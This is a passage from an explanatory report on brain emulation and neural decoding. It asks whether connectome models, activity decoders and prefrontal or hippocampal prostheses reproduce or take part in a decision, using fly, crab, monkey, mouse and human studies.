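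For a decision, the most serious omission is probably internal state. The model can't be hungry or full, and it doesn't learn, so the same taste always produces the same average response. A living fly's response depends on when it last ate. Ana's answer to a job offer may likewise depend on how she slept and what happened the last time she moved. A model that included all her wiring but left these out could weigh the offer differently.

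### A virtual body and a worm's brain

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company whose team includes Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and then eats. According to Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to a published model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain, but the system uses only a handful of them to control the body. Other programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into steps. The team chose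 by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. It also calls the visual input somewhat "decorative" because that input barely influences behaviour. The virtual fly's walking is therefore no evidence that the brain model is right. Its switch to cleaning itself is better evidence, because the signal that triggers the switch does pass through the connectome.

Critics wanted more evidence than a video. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports their questions, including whether the model showed the activity a real fly uses to track its heading, and how it controlled a body when it didn't include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

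*The digital sphinx* made a similar criticism. Researchers at the University of Washington used an artificial neural network to connect the wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body, then trained the artificial network until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so a virtual fly can evidently walk well without a fly's wiring. The paper's reviewers supported its criticism of Eon but wanted to see whether a shuffled or random network would have done as well as the worm's. One pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm.

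A later study by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, included controls of this kind. It applied Shiu's settings unchanged to another fly's connectome, with 172,433 neurons across the brain and nerve cord. The team tested 15 pathways of known function against criteria written in advance, and compared each with a rewired network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but got different partners. Seven pathways passed outright, including sugar and bitter. Water did not activate MN9, although it does in Shiu's model and in thirsty flies. The neuron that triggers escape could not drive its muscle until the team added a connection to stand in for a missing gap junction.

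In a simulated body, this network reached 95% of the odour sources placed behind walls, compared with 18% for the rewired version. When the team replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off, the virtual fly reached 2%, so both the wiring and the sensory feedback mattered. The model was still far from matching a real fly. Activating one steering neuron turned the virtual fly away from the stimulated side, whereas a living fly turns towards it.

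### Worm, fish, fly and mouse

The fly is unusual in having both a complete wiring diagram and a whole-brain model that makes testable predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues compared the fly with other laboratory animals as of 2025.

| Animal | Activity recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About half of its neurons | About ten complete connectomes | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
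| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete adult brain and nerve cord | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Proof of concept |

Size is no longer the main obstacle to simulation. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Dueweke, 2025) describes a supercomputer model of the whole mouse cortex. But researchers still have to infer most of the wiring in mouse models from partial data, and more computing power cannot supply the missing measurements.

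The most common method for recording large numbers of neurons takes between 1 and 30 readings a second, too few to catch every spike. Mapping the synapses requires a dead, sliced brain, and researchers very rarely have both wiring and activity from the same animal. Building Ana's model would require reading her synapses while she is alive, which these methods cannot do at any scale.

### Eleven levels of detail

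Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels at which someone might model a brain, each with finer detail than the one before.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Computational modules, as in traditional AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, by average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
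| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | The complexes that proteins form |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit in the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules and their random movements |
| 11 | Quantum effects in and between molecules |

Shiu's model is a simple version of level 4. Whether that is enough detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In a system with scale separation, small-scale events affect the larger scale only through their averages or totals, so a model can leave out the small scale and still be accurate. For example, an engineer can predict a computer's logic without following each electron. Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones. Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom polled at their workshop expected a brain emulation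 to need something between levels 4 and 6.

Nobody knows whether the brain has such a scale, and a rough model may be good enough for one decision but not for another. A level 4 model without any chemistry predicts much of how a fly responds to sugar, but it would need at least some of the chemistry to predict how hunger changes that response. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give an example of an error that could matter to one person and hardly show up in general tests. If synapses store memories, the emulation could lack memories stored in synapses that the tracing software missed.

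### The crab's rhythm

Even a model at the right level of detail needs the right settings, which are hard to find by matching activity. An example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, comes from three kinds of neuron that fire repeatedly in a fixed order. Pacemaker neurons fire first and inhibit the other two kinds, which then recover one after the other.

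Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, with different combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Widely different combinations produced almost exactly the same rhythm. Later work with other models and methods has found the same. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, simulated circuits were evolved to produce the rhythm with the same order and similar timing, yet 7 of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* searched all 31 membrane and synapse settings of a model of the crab's circuit. It also examined whether the working settings form one connected region, which would let an animal drift from one to another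 without losing the rhythm.

Disturbing circuits that look alike in ordinary conditions can reveal that they have quite different limits. Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues found that as a crab's ganglion warms from 7 to 23 °C, its rhythm speeds up several-fold while its neurons still fire at the same points in the cycle. Above that range, the rhythm breaks down in different ways in different animals. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* reports that the crab's stomach and heart rhythms are both robust to extreme acidity and alkalinity but respond differently.

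Some settings also matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* found that a model of the pyloric circuit tolerated changes in its synapses better than changes in the electrical properties of its neurons. This fits Llinás's law, named after the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, who argued in the late 1980s that a neuron of one type cannot replace one of another type, even if it has exactly the same connections and releases the same transmitter. For example, a cell from the thalamus would not work in place of one from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, because the two respond to the same input with different patterns of firing.

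Shiu's model doesn't follow this principle, since all its neurons have the same electrical properties, but most of its predictions are still correct. Perhaps the feeding circuit depends less on its cells' individual properties than a rhythm does. Or the tests may have been too coarse to show the difference, since it is much easier to predict whether a proboscis moves at all than when each neuron fires.

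### What "the same flow" can mean in a network

On the strictest reading, reproducing the information flow in Ana's brain requires every neuron in the model to spike at the same times as its counterpart in her brain. This defines the type of decision so narrowly that Ana's own brain would not repeat it.

On a looser reading, the model only has to match the pattern of activity across populations of neurons, such as the rise in activity that Platt and colleagues describe before a monkey moves its eyes. Many versions of the crab circuit would pass an equivalent test. So might models of Ana that give pay and distance quite different weights but happen to produce the same answer to this offer.

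As with the A-B-D circuit, it seems best to require the same response to disturbance, but only within stated limits, because two crabs can respond alike up to 23 °C and differently above it. The limits should also depend on what the disturbance does. Two students can give the same proof even if only one of them would faint in a hot room. Likewise, Ana's model can make her decision even if it fails at a different temperature from her brain. But it must respond as she would to a lower salary or a change in her sister's health, because those changes bear on her reasons. Tiredness is harder to classify. If a bad night makes Ana cautious and her model reckless, the two weigh risk differently when tired. That might mean they were never quite the same decider, but her friends might also say that Ana isn't herself after a bad night, so the difference may not count against the model.

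### Tests for an emulation

Linssen and Koene propose judging an emulation with tests at two levels. The network-level tests compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between their spikes vary, how closely groups of neurons synchronise, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can also catch software faults, such as overly long time steps that make neurons fire together more than they should.

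At the level of behaviour, Linssen and Koene suggest standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding, along with questions about the person's own memories and field of expertise. In the Stroop test, for example, someone sees the name of one colour printed in another colour and has to name the ink colour. The emulation should match the person's score rather than improve on it, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They would give the first tests straight after the emulation starts, before life without a biological body has had time to change its personality and goals.

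They acknowledge that no standard battery of tests exists, that nobody knows what score is good enough, and that even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. Many people with similar scores on planning tests would still give different answers to the same job offer. A more direct test of Ana's decision would give her and the model a series of invented offers in which the salary falls or the distance grows a little at a time, and compare the points at which each starts to refuse. Ana would have to take the test several times to show how much her own answers vary, since nobody could expect the model's answers to match hers more closely than hers match each other.

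## Reading and predicting a choice from recorded brain activity

Shiu's team built a fly model from a wiring diagram and then checked the model's behaviour. Other researchers start from recorded brain activity, and some can predict what an animal will choose before it moves.

### A monkey's choice as it forms

Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, tracked two monkeys' choices as the animals were making them. The monkeys did the drifting-dots task that Platt and colleagues describe, but they watched for up to 1.2 seconds and then reached for a left or right target instead of shifting their gaze. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together. Electrodes with 192 channels recorded spikes in the areas of cortex that plan and control arm movements.

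A decoder is a program that works out from brain activity what an animal is seeing, doing or about to do. This one was very simple. Every 10 milliseconds it counted the latest spikes on each channel, multiplied each count by a fixed weight and added up the results. The team had set the weights using earlier trials. The total, called the decision variable or DV, gives the odds of one choice over the other. If positive values favour the right-hand target,

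probability of choosing right = 1 / (1 + e^(−DV)).

A DV of 0 means even odds, a DV of 1 means a 73% chance of "right", and a DV of 3 means 95%. The decoder did no better than chance until about a quarter of a second after the dots appeared. By the end of the longest trials, it was correct 99% of the time for one monkey and 98% for the other.

The DV often swung widely within a single trial. To test whether these swings predicted the monkey's choice, Peixoto's team had the computer remove the dots as soon as the DV reached a chosen value, which made the monkey answer at once. The monkeys' choices matched the formula's odds to within 2 percentage points on average. The motion on the screen alone predicted about 73% of choices, and including the DV at the moment the dots vanished raised that by more than 10 percentage points.

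Sometimes the DV settled on one side and then crossed to the other. The team detected 2,712 of these apparent changes of mind. They were more common early in a trial and when the motion was weak, and they corrected mistakes more often than they caused them, as earlier studies of behaviour had found. The decoder was trained only on final choices, so its training did not favour this pattern.

Faint pulses of extra motion, added at chosen moments, also slightly shifted the monkeys' choices, but less so when the decision variable (DV) was already large or the trial had gone on for longer. This weaker effect looks like commitment, the point after which more evidence makes little difference.

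### Why the decoder doesn't choose

According to Stanford, where the team worked, Peixoto would watch the decoder's trace without seeing the dots or the monkey, and tell the lab manager, "He's going to choose right." He was correct 80 to 90% of the time. Peixoto predicted the monkey's choices without making them, and so did the decoder. Reversing the sign of all the decoder's weights would have made it predict the wrong target nearly every time, but the monkey would still have reached for the same target.

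The trials in which the computer removed the dots are a partial exception, because it could remove them while the DV favoured "right", at a moment when the monkey's leaning might soon have changed. An employer could influence Ana's answer in the same way by phoning for it on her most hopeful evening, but she would still have weighed the options herself.

A decoder may predict a choice by detecting the planned movement, without detecting the deliberation that led to it. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* describes a decoder that learned only from trials with one available target but was still highly reliable when monkeys had a free choice. The monkeys had no options to compare in the one-target trials, so the decoder must have learned to recognise a planned reach. In *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*,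 activity further forward in monkeys' brains first represented what the animal judged it had seen, and only later the movement it would make.

Activity that predicts a choice can also reflect habit. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* describes a neuron that was active after a run of left choices, even when the mouse was about to go right. Peixoto and colleagues call the decision variable "only a proxy" for the brain's decision state, because it comes from relatively few neurons in one region.

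### Button presses and brain scans

The best-known attempt to predict human choices is a 2008 study by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes how people lay in a scanner and chose freely between two buttons, one for each hand, while letters went by on a screen. Afterwards they reported which letter was showing when they decided. The scanner measured blood oxygen, which follows neural activity slowly and indirectly.

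Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, reports that Soon's team could predict which button a person would press four or more seconds ahead with about 60% accuracy. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment, focusing on the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, where the predictive activity had appeared earliest. Soon's group later applied the method to a choice between two arithmetic operations.

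*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes these results as showing that an unconscious process has already "decided" while the person still feels undecided. An accuracy of 60% is too low to support that. If both buttons are equally likely and so are both kinds of error, a prediction with 60% accuracy carries about 0.03 bits of information about a one-bit choice, whereas the monkey decoder's 99% carries about 0.92. Aaronson wrote a program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, using only the keys they had already pressed, and it was correct about 70% of the time.

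The scans may therefore show a slight leaning that the person can still overcome. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* argues that the scan studies give no good reason to doubt that "torn" decisions, in which several options seem equally good, are undetermined. Choosing between two buttons is also a poor model of Ana's choice, because there is no reason to prefer either button. Even perfect prediction of button presses would reveal little about how someone weighs pay against distance.

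### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

A decoder infers a choice from brain activity. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) instead predicted neural activity from what an animal sees. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice that watched videos with their heads fixed but were free to walk on a treadmill.

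Their model is an artificial neural network with four parts:

- **Perspective** uses the position of the mouse's eye to work out how the screen looks from there.
- **Modulation** turns walking speed and pupil size into an estimate of how alert the mouse is.
- **The core** combines these into a changing set of visual features, and does most of the computing.
- **The readout** predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at one place in the image.

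The team trained a single core on over 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse.

The model's score was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the best correlation any model could achieve given how much the neurons' responses vary, so a perfect model would score 1. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching video, the model's score for the typical neuron was above 0.65. Models trained only on that mouse needed over an hour of recordings to reach the same score. The shared core also improved predictions for moving dots, flashing dots and noise patterns, although it had been trained only on natural videos. For neurons that respond strongly to edges at a particular angle, the model's estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the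 measured one.

Success on new kinds of image shows that the model isn't just a store of recordings, but not that it works as the cortex does, because the neurons in the model are only outputs. Setting one of them to zero changes no other neuron in the model, whereas silencing a neuron in a living mouse changes the input to every neuron it connects to. Researchers can at least use Shiu's fly model to try to predict the effects of such an intervention.

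The model's readout weights contain some information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues used the weights alone to sort neurons into 11 anatomical types with 32% accuracy, against 9% by chance, and into four visual areas with 68% accuracy, against 25%. Related studies used the weights to help predict which neurons connect. What a neuron responds to is evidently related to its type, location and connections. But weights that help predict the wiring do not reproduce it, and *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* cites a finding that networks optimised to predict neurons' responses might miss the hierarchy in which visual areas are organised.

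The mice were also only watching, so they made no decision that the model could share. Wang's team hopes to extend the approach to more of the brain and to animals that move freely.

### The theory of neural emulators

*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) makes the much bolder claim that a model of this kind, trained only to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour, could with enough data become indistinguishable from the animal, even in its conscious experience, without anyone needing to understand the mechanism. Mitelut calls such a model an emulator, but this report has so far used "emulation" only for models that reproduce the mechanism.

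A neural emulator learns two rules from data. One predicts the next state of the recorded brain activity from its present state and the animal's input, and the other predicts behaviour from the activity. The recordings can be as fine as single spikes or as coarse as a brain scan. Mitelut expects accuracy to rise with finer recordings and more data.

The central conjecture is that behaviour and conscious states depend on which neural states occur, not on what caused them. As evidence, Mitelut cites surgery on awake patients, in which electrical stimulation can produce emotions, images and the desire to act. He also imagines replacing the natural inputs to two neurons with artificial ones that deliver identical signals. The neurons would fire just as before, so no one could detect the change from their activity alone.

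The conjecture is hard to accept for decisions. Suppose a surgeon's electrode put Ana's brain into exactly the state it would have reached on Thursday evening. She would be committed to accepting the job, but not because of the pay. She has made a decision if the word means only the final intention, but the surgeon has skipped most of the decision if it includes the weighing.

A model also probably couldn't learn the right mechanism from observation alone. In Ay and Polani's example, X and Y always agree, so no amount of observation reveals whether Z depends on X alone or on both. A neural emulator with unlimited data from that system could learn either version. Noise in a real brain would help, since parts that usually agree would sometimes differ. Recordings made while experimenters stimulate the brain would also help. Mitelut appeals to the universal approximation theorem, under which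 a large enough network can approximate any function in a very broad class. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right function, or that the network's parts will correspond to the brain's.

Mitelut's strongest claim is about an "ideal emulator", made from unlimited data at unlimited detail. He takes it as an axiom that no empirical test could distinguish the emulator's behaviour or conscious states from those of its source. He says one can think of the emulator as a complete biophysical copy of a nervous system, down to its atoms. That makes the axiom plausible, but such a copy includes the mechanism that the theory was supposed to do without.

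For practical models, Mitelut estimates that recording 15 rodents continuously for two years at 128 sites each would give around 100 trillion data points, about as many as he estimates were used to train the language model GPT-4. However, a mouse has roughly 100 million neurons, so each site would have to represent hundreds of thousands of them, and more hours of recording would not separate those neurons. Mitelut reports no experiment and accepts that whether practical recordings are enough is an empirical question.

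He is more convincing when he accepts, as Sandberg and Bostrom do, that noise and chaos can make even a good model behave differently from the brain.

### How often a perfect copy would agree

Suppose Ana's brain, in the state it is in on Thursday evening, would accept the job with probability *p* and refuse it with probability 1 − *p*. A perfect emulation has the same probabilities, but its noise is independent of hers. The two agree if both accept or both refuse, so

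probability of agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

A crude predictor with no model of Ana's brain could always name the answer she is more likely to give. It would be right with probability *p*, or 1 − *p* if she is more likely to refuse.

| Probability that Ana accepts | Perfect emulation agrees | Crude predictor agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
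| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When *p* is at least one half, the predictor's accuracy exceeds the emulation's by (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*). The gap is largest at *p* = 0.75 and disappears only when the two options are equally likely or the choice is certain. The emulation matches Ana less often because it sometimes gives the less likely answer, as she does, but not always on the same occasions. If Ana could face the same Thursday twice, she would have only a 58% chance of making the same choice both times at *p* = 0.7. A model that matched her more often than that would forecast her choices better than a perfect copy, but it might not reproduce any part of how she decides.

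Matching outputs therefore can't show that the two processes are the same. Comparing how often the model and Ana give each answer would help. If Ana accepts with probability *p* = 0.7, she would accept ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so ten repetitions would usually expose a predictor that always outputs yes. The emulation could run ten times from the same saved state, but Ana makes Thursday's decision only once. Researchers would have to give her similar offers instead and judge how similar they need to be.

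Even matching the brain's choice frequencies wouldn't be enough to show that a model makes the brain's own decision, because a coin weighted to land on "accept" 70% of the time could match them too. The coin would fail the test with gradually changing offers, since its odds don't depend on the offer. But a detailed enough table, with a separately weighted coin for each offer, could still pass, so internal interventions matter as well.

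### Whether a brain can be copied exactly

The agreement formula applies when the emulation's noise is independent of Ana's. If engineers could copy every detail that affects her choice, including the sources of her noise, the two might agree every time, but the laws of physics may not allow this. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If the brain amplifies quantum events until they affect whether a neuron fires, no scan could capture everything that goes into a choice.

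Aaronson treats this as an open scientific question. He thinks the evidence is overwhelming that the brain computes and stores information in classical, non-quantum ways, so he is concerned only with tiny quantum effects that the brain might magnify. He is sceptical of the picture he builds on this idea, and claims only that it is coherent and that future discoveries could refute it.

Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can give precise odds, and Aaronson regards such an atom as entirely mechanistic. He is interested in whether people are unpredictable in a stronger sense, where no outside observer could give reliable odds on what they will do. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. An emulation with the right *p* for every offer would show that Ana isn't unpredictable in this way, even if it agreed with her only 58% of the time. If she is unpredictable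 in this way, engineers might never get *p* exactly right.

Aaronson cares about copying because he sees no operational difference between a perfect predictor of someone's actions and a second copy of that person, a view he also applies to Newcomb's problem. He asks what right we have to call one system Ana and another a mere model if both respond to every situation as Ana would. The clamp test suggests an answer, since it distinguished the A-B-D circuit from a lookup table with the same outputs. Aaronson may still be right in practice, since running something organised like Ana's brain might be the only feasible way to predict everything she would do.

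### Noise and reasons

In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) argues that noise threatens emulation even without quantum limits. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard treats the brain's noise as a margin for error, but Shores replies that the noise is useful. He cites research in which continuous, analogue noise helped artificial neural networks learn by letting them try new settings, and he doubts that a digital imitation would do as well.

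Shores also doubts that engineers could imitate the brain's noise at all. Some research suggests that it is "1/f" noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones and an event can have lasting effects. He follows the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot in calling this "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. But lasting effects and extreme events are separate properties, and 1/f noise can follow a bell curve. Programmers routinely generate 1/f noise on ordinary computers, so the difficulty seems to be measuring Ana's noise well enough to imitate it.

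Shores uses a slot machine to illustrate a harder problem. If a copy always gave the same results as the original, its owner could predict the original, which would no longer be a game of chance. A copy that produced its own random results would preserve chance, but its history would soon differ from the original's. Shores concludes that an emulated person would likewise diverge from the original, and might even be a different person from the start. According to Shores, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that noise rules out an exact match, but not that it prevents the emulation from having meaningful brain states.

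Drift over years matters a lot for whether Ana survives as her emulation, but less for Thursday's decision. If she and the model both accept because the pay outweighs the distance, they have made the same type of decision, even if they disagree about everything ten years later.

The best reply to Shores is that the noise in Ana's brain is not one of her reasons for accepting. If her sister asks why she accepted, she will mention the salary, not a random release of neurotransmitter. A model that responds to the salary as she does, but with different random events inside it, shares what matters about her decision. Aaronson supports part of this reply, since he agrees that merely probabilistic randomness has nothing to do with what most people call freedom.

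The amount of noise is a separate issue from the individual random events. Shores cites work suggesting that variable firing helps the brain estimate its own uncertainty. If so, this variability would be part of how Ana weighs her options. If engineers removed all the noise from her emulation, it might always give the likelier answer, as the crude predictor does. It would then agree with her more often but be a worse copy, because it would never hesitate over an offer that leaves her torn.

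Noise is also hard to identify from outside. Peixoto and colleagues found that swings in the DV did not come mainly from changes in the dots, but that doesn't make the swings random. Some may have come from the memory of earlier trials or from a habit, as in the mice. If Ana remembers on Wednesday how lonely she was after her last move, and this turns her against the job, the recording may show only an unexplained fluctuation. A model that replaced that fluctuation with random noise of the same size would leave out one of her reasons.

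## A chip that takes over part of a decision

Peixoto's decoder predicted monkeys' choices without contributing to them. A group from Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and the universities of Southern California and Kentucky built a device that also sends signals back into the brain while the animal is choosing. Hampson, Gerhardt and colleagues (2012) describe it in *Facilitation and restoration of cognitive function in primate prefrontal cortex* as the first successful prosthesis for a disrupted mental function in a primate brain. If an injury damaged part of Ana's brain and a chip did that part's work, the silicon would be in her head instead of across town, and it would help produce her answer to the employer.

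### The monkey experiment

The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has layers. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front, neurons in layers 2 and 3 combine signals about what the animal perceives. They send signals down to layer 5, whose larger neurons carry much of the cortex's output to other parts of the brain. The team's electrodes had some contacts in layers 2 and 3 and others 1.35 millimetres below, in layer 5.

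Five rhesus monkeys spent two years learning a memory game. A clip-art picture appeared on a screen, and the monkey moved its hand to place a cursor on it. The screen went blank for a while, and then the picture returned among one to seven others. Choosing it again earned a drop of juice. *Closing the loop in primate prefrontal cortex* (Opris, Fuqua and colleagues, 2012) describes a variant in which the monkey had to choose the place where the picture had been, whatever picture was there now. Every trial used new pictures in random positions. Trained monkeys were right 70 to 75% of the time.

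The device relies on a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model, which takes the firing of several layer 2/3 neurons and calculates the layer 5 firing that goes with it on correct trials. Opris (2013), in *Inter-laminar microcircuits across neocortex*, identifies it as a Volterra model, a standard way to describe a system whose response depends on its recent past. With only one input *x*, and without the higher terms, the drive on a layer 5 neuron at time *t* is

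*u*(*t*) = *k*₀ + Σ *k*₁(*a*) *x*(*t* − *a*) + Σ *k*₂(*a*, *b*) *x*(*t* − *a*) *x*(*t* − *b*).

Here *x* is 1 when the layer 2/3 neuron spikes and 0 otherwise. The function *k*₁ gives the effect of a spike that occurred *a* milliseconds ago, and *k*₂ gives the extra effect of a pair of spikes. Like the model of the mouse's visual cortex, this model was fitted to recordings, but it becomes part of a mechanism because engineers connect its input and output to the brain.

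After the choice screen appeared and before the monkey finished responding, a stimulator sent pulses of 50 to 70 microamps to layer 5. To imitate a brain injury, the team gave the monkeys cocaine, which disrupts communication between the layers. *Scientists Use Prosthetic Device to Restore and Improve Impaired Decision-Making Ability* (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, 2012) reports that performance fell 13% below normal on the drug, then rose to 10% above normal with the device on, while the drug was still active. The press release doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. Either way, the monkeys would still have chosen the wrong picture roughly 15 to 23% of the time with the device on. Hampson and colleagues report that the stimulation also helped monkeys that had not had the drug.

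The team compared stimulated trials with unstimulated ones and also tested the wrong pattern. In *Prefrontal cortical microcircuits bind perception to executive control*, Opris, Santos and colleagues (2013) describe controls with the same number and strength of pulses, in the same place, but in a different arrangement. In the group's earlier studies, scrambled pulses had made the monkeys less accurate, and an "anti-phase" pattern had lowered accuracy below the unstimulated level.

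### A recording or a calculation

Accounts differ on whether the device replayed a recorded pattern or computed one from the monkey's current brain activity. The Wake Forest press release describes a device that detected when a monkey was likely to choose wrongly and played back a "correct" pattern it had recorded earlier. IOP Publishing's *Neural implant recovers ability to make decisions* (2012) describes a model that used current layer 2/3 signals to predict what layer 5 should do. In *What Is the Evidence for Inter-laminar Integration in a Prefrontal Cortical Minicolumn?*, Opris, Chang and Noga (2017) write that the pattern came from successful trials and that the device delivered it when layer 2/3 was firing inappropriately.

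A fixed recording, like the tape, would be the same whichever picture the monkey had seen, whereas a calculated pattern, like the A-B-D circuit's, could change with the picture. A fixed recording couldn't have contained the answer, because the pictures were new and their positions random. If it helped, it must have strengthened something the monkey's brain was already doing. A calculated pattern could have carried information about the answer, but only information that the model had taken from the monkey's own neurons, so in both cases the memory of the picture was the monkey's.

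Opris, Santos and colleagues also found that stimulation helped most when the target was in the direction that the recorded neurons preferred. They suggest that the pulses help the stimulated neurons win a competition to control the response. The monkeys' accuracy improved across the other locations too, whereas a device that simply drove the hand in the preferred direction would have reduced it there.

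### Memory implants in people

The human studies concern the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories of events. The patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had already implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. A MIMO model predicted the firing of CA1, one region of the hippocampus, from the firing of CA3, a region that sends signals to it. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that patients' memory for images improved by 37% over baseline when they received the patterns associated with correct answers. The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports a similar improvement of about 35% in eight patients, and cautions that nobody has yet established whether the effect extends to larger groups and other tasks.

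In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memories of a particular kind. From each of 14 patients' own recordings, they derived five fixed patterns, one each for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They delivered a pattern for four seconds as the patient looked at a picture. Between 15 and 75 minutes later, the patient rated how familiar that picture and two others were.

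When the pattern matched the picture's category, memory improved significantly in 9 of 67 combinations of patient and category and worsened in 5. When it didn't match, memory improved in 7 and worsened in 9. This difference is too small to show that the patterns were specific to their categories, and Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns were probably less specific than intended. Each patient had only six or seven matching trials per category, so the study had about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination. The results were better in the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. In that group, matching patterns produced nine improvements and two declines, while mismatched patterns produced as many declines as improvements.

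*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, from the same laboratories, extends the method to people with a history of head impact or brain injury. Memory prostheses are still "largely exploratory", according to the review *Advances in neuroprostheses*.

In Roeder's study, the patients clearly made the decisions. The stimulation ended long before they rated the pictures, so it affected what they remembered but played no part in the rating itself. A similar implant might help Ana remember the salary on Thursday, as a notebook would, but she would still decide how much the salary mattered to her.

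### Relay, hint or force

The monkeys are a harder case because the pulses arrived while the animals were choosing. Sam Deadwyler, the study's senior author, compared the device to "flipping a switch" that turns on a decision. Scientific American's *Could a Neural Implant Correct Errant Thoughts?* suggests that a future implant might help people with "a gentle reminder".

Suppose Ana injured her spinal cord and an implant carried commands from her brain to her hand. If it failed on Thursday, she would be unable to sign for the job, but she would already have decided to accept it, because the implant only relays her choice. According to *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*, a motor prosthesis connects the brain to something outside it, while a cortical prosthesis connects brain tissue to brain tissue. The monkeys' device worked after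 a monkey saw the pictures and before it selected one, so a failure could change which picture the monkey chose.

The pulses resemble a hint only in that they can change a choice without determining it. If Ana's sister reminds her how lonely she was after her last move, Ana can ask herself whether that would happen again. A monkey can't consider the pulses and reject them, because they act on the process it would use to consider them.

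The experimenters also did not force the monkeys' choice. The device made the monkeys more likely to pick the picture they had seen, although it had not received that picture as input. By contrast, a surgeon who stimulates a patient's motor cortex can make the patient's hand move regardless of what the patient wants.

The monkey made the decision, and the device was part of the mechanism it used to do so. The device had no memory of the picture and couldn't move the cursor. It wasn't an adviser, because the monkey didn't assess its output, or a delegate, because the monkey didn't authorise it to choose. A different output from the device might have changed the monkey's choice, but the same is true of many groups of neurons.

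The team tuned the model to correct trials, but a faithful replacement for a monkey's neurons would also reproduce its mistakes, on 25 to 30% of trials. The device raised accuracy above normal, so it wasn't an emulation of the tissue it assisted. This hardly matters when the experimenters know which picture is right. But a job offer has no established right answer, so engineers would have to tune Ana's chip to something else, such as decisions she made when well rested, decisions she was later glad of, or decisions her doctor thought sensible. Chips tuned in these different ways might produce different answers to the same offer. If engineers used the decisions her doctor thought sensible, the doctor's opinion would influence her deliberation without her ever having a chance to disagree with it.

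### When the pattern is wrong

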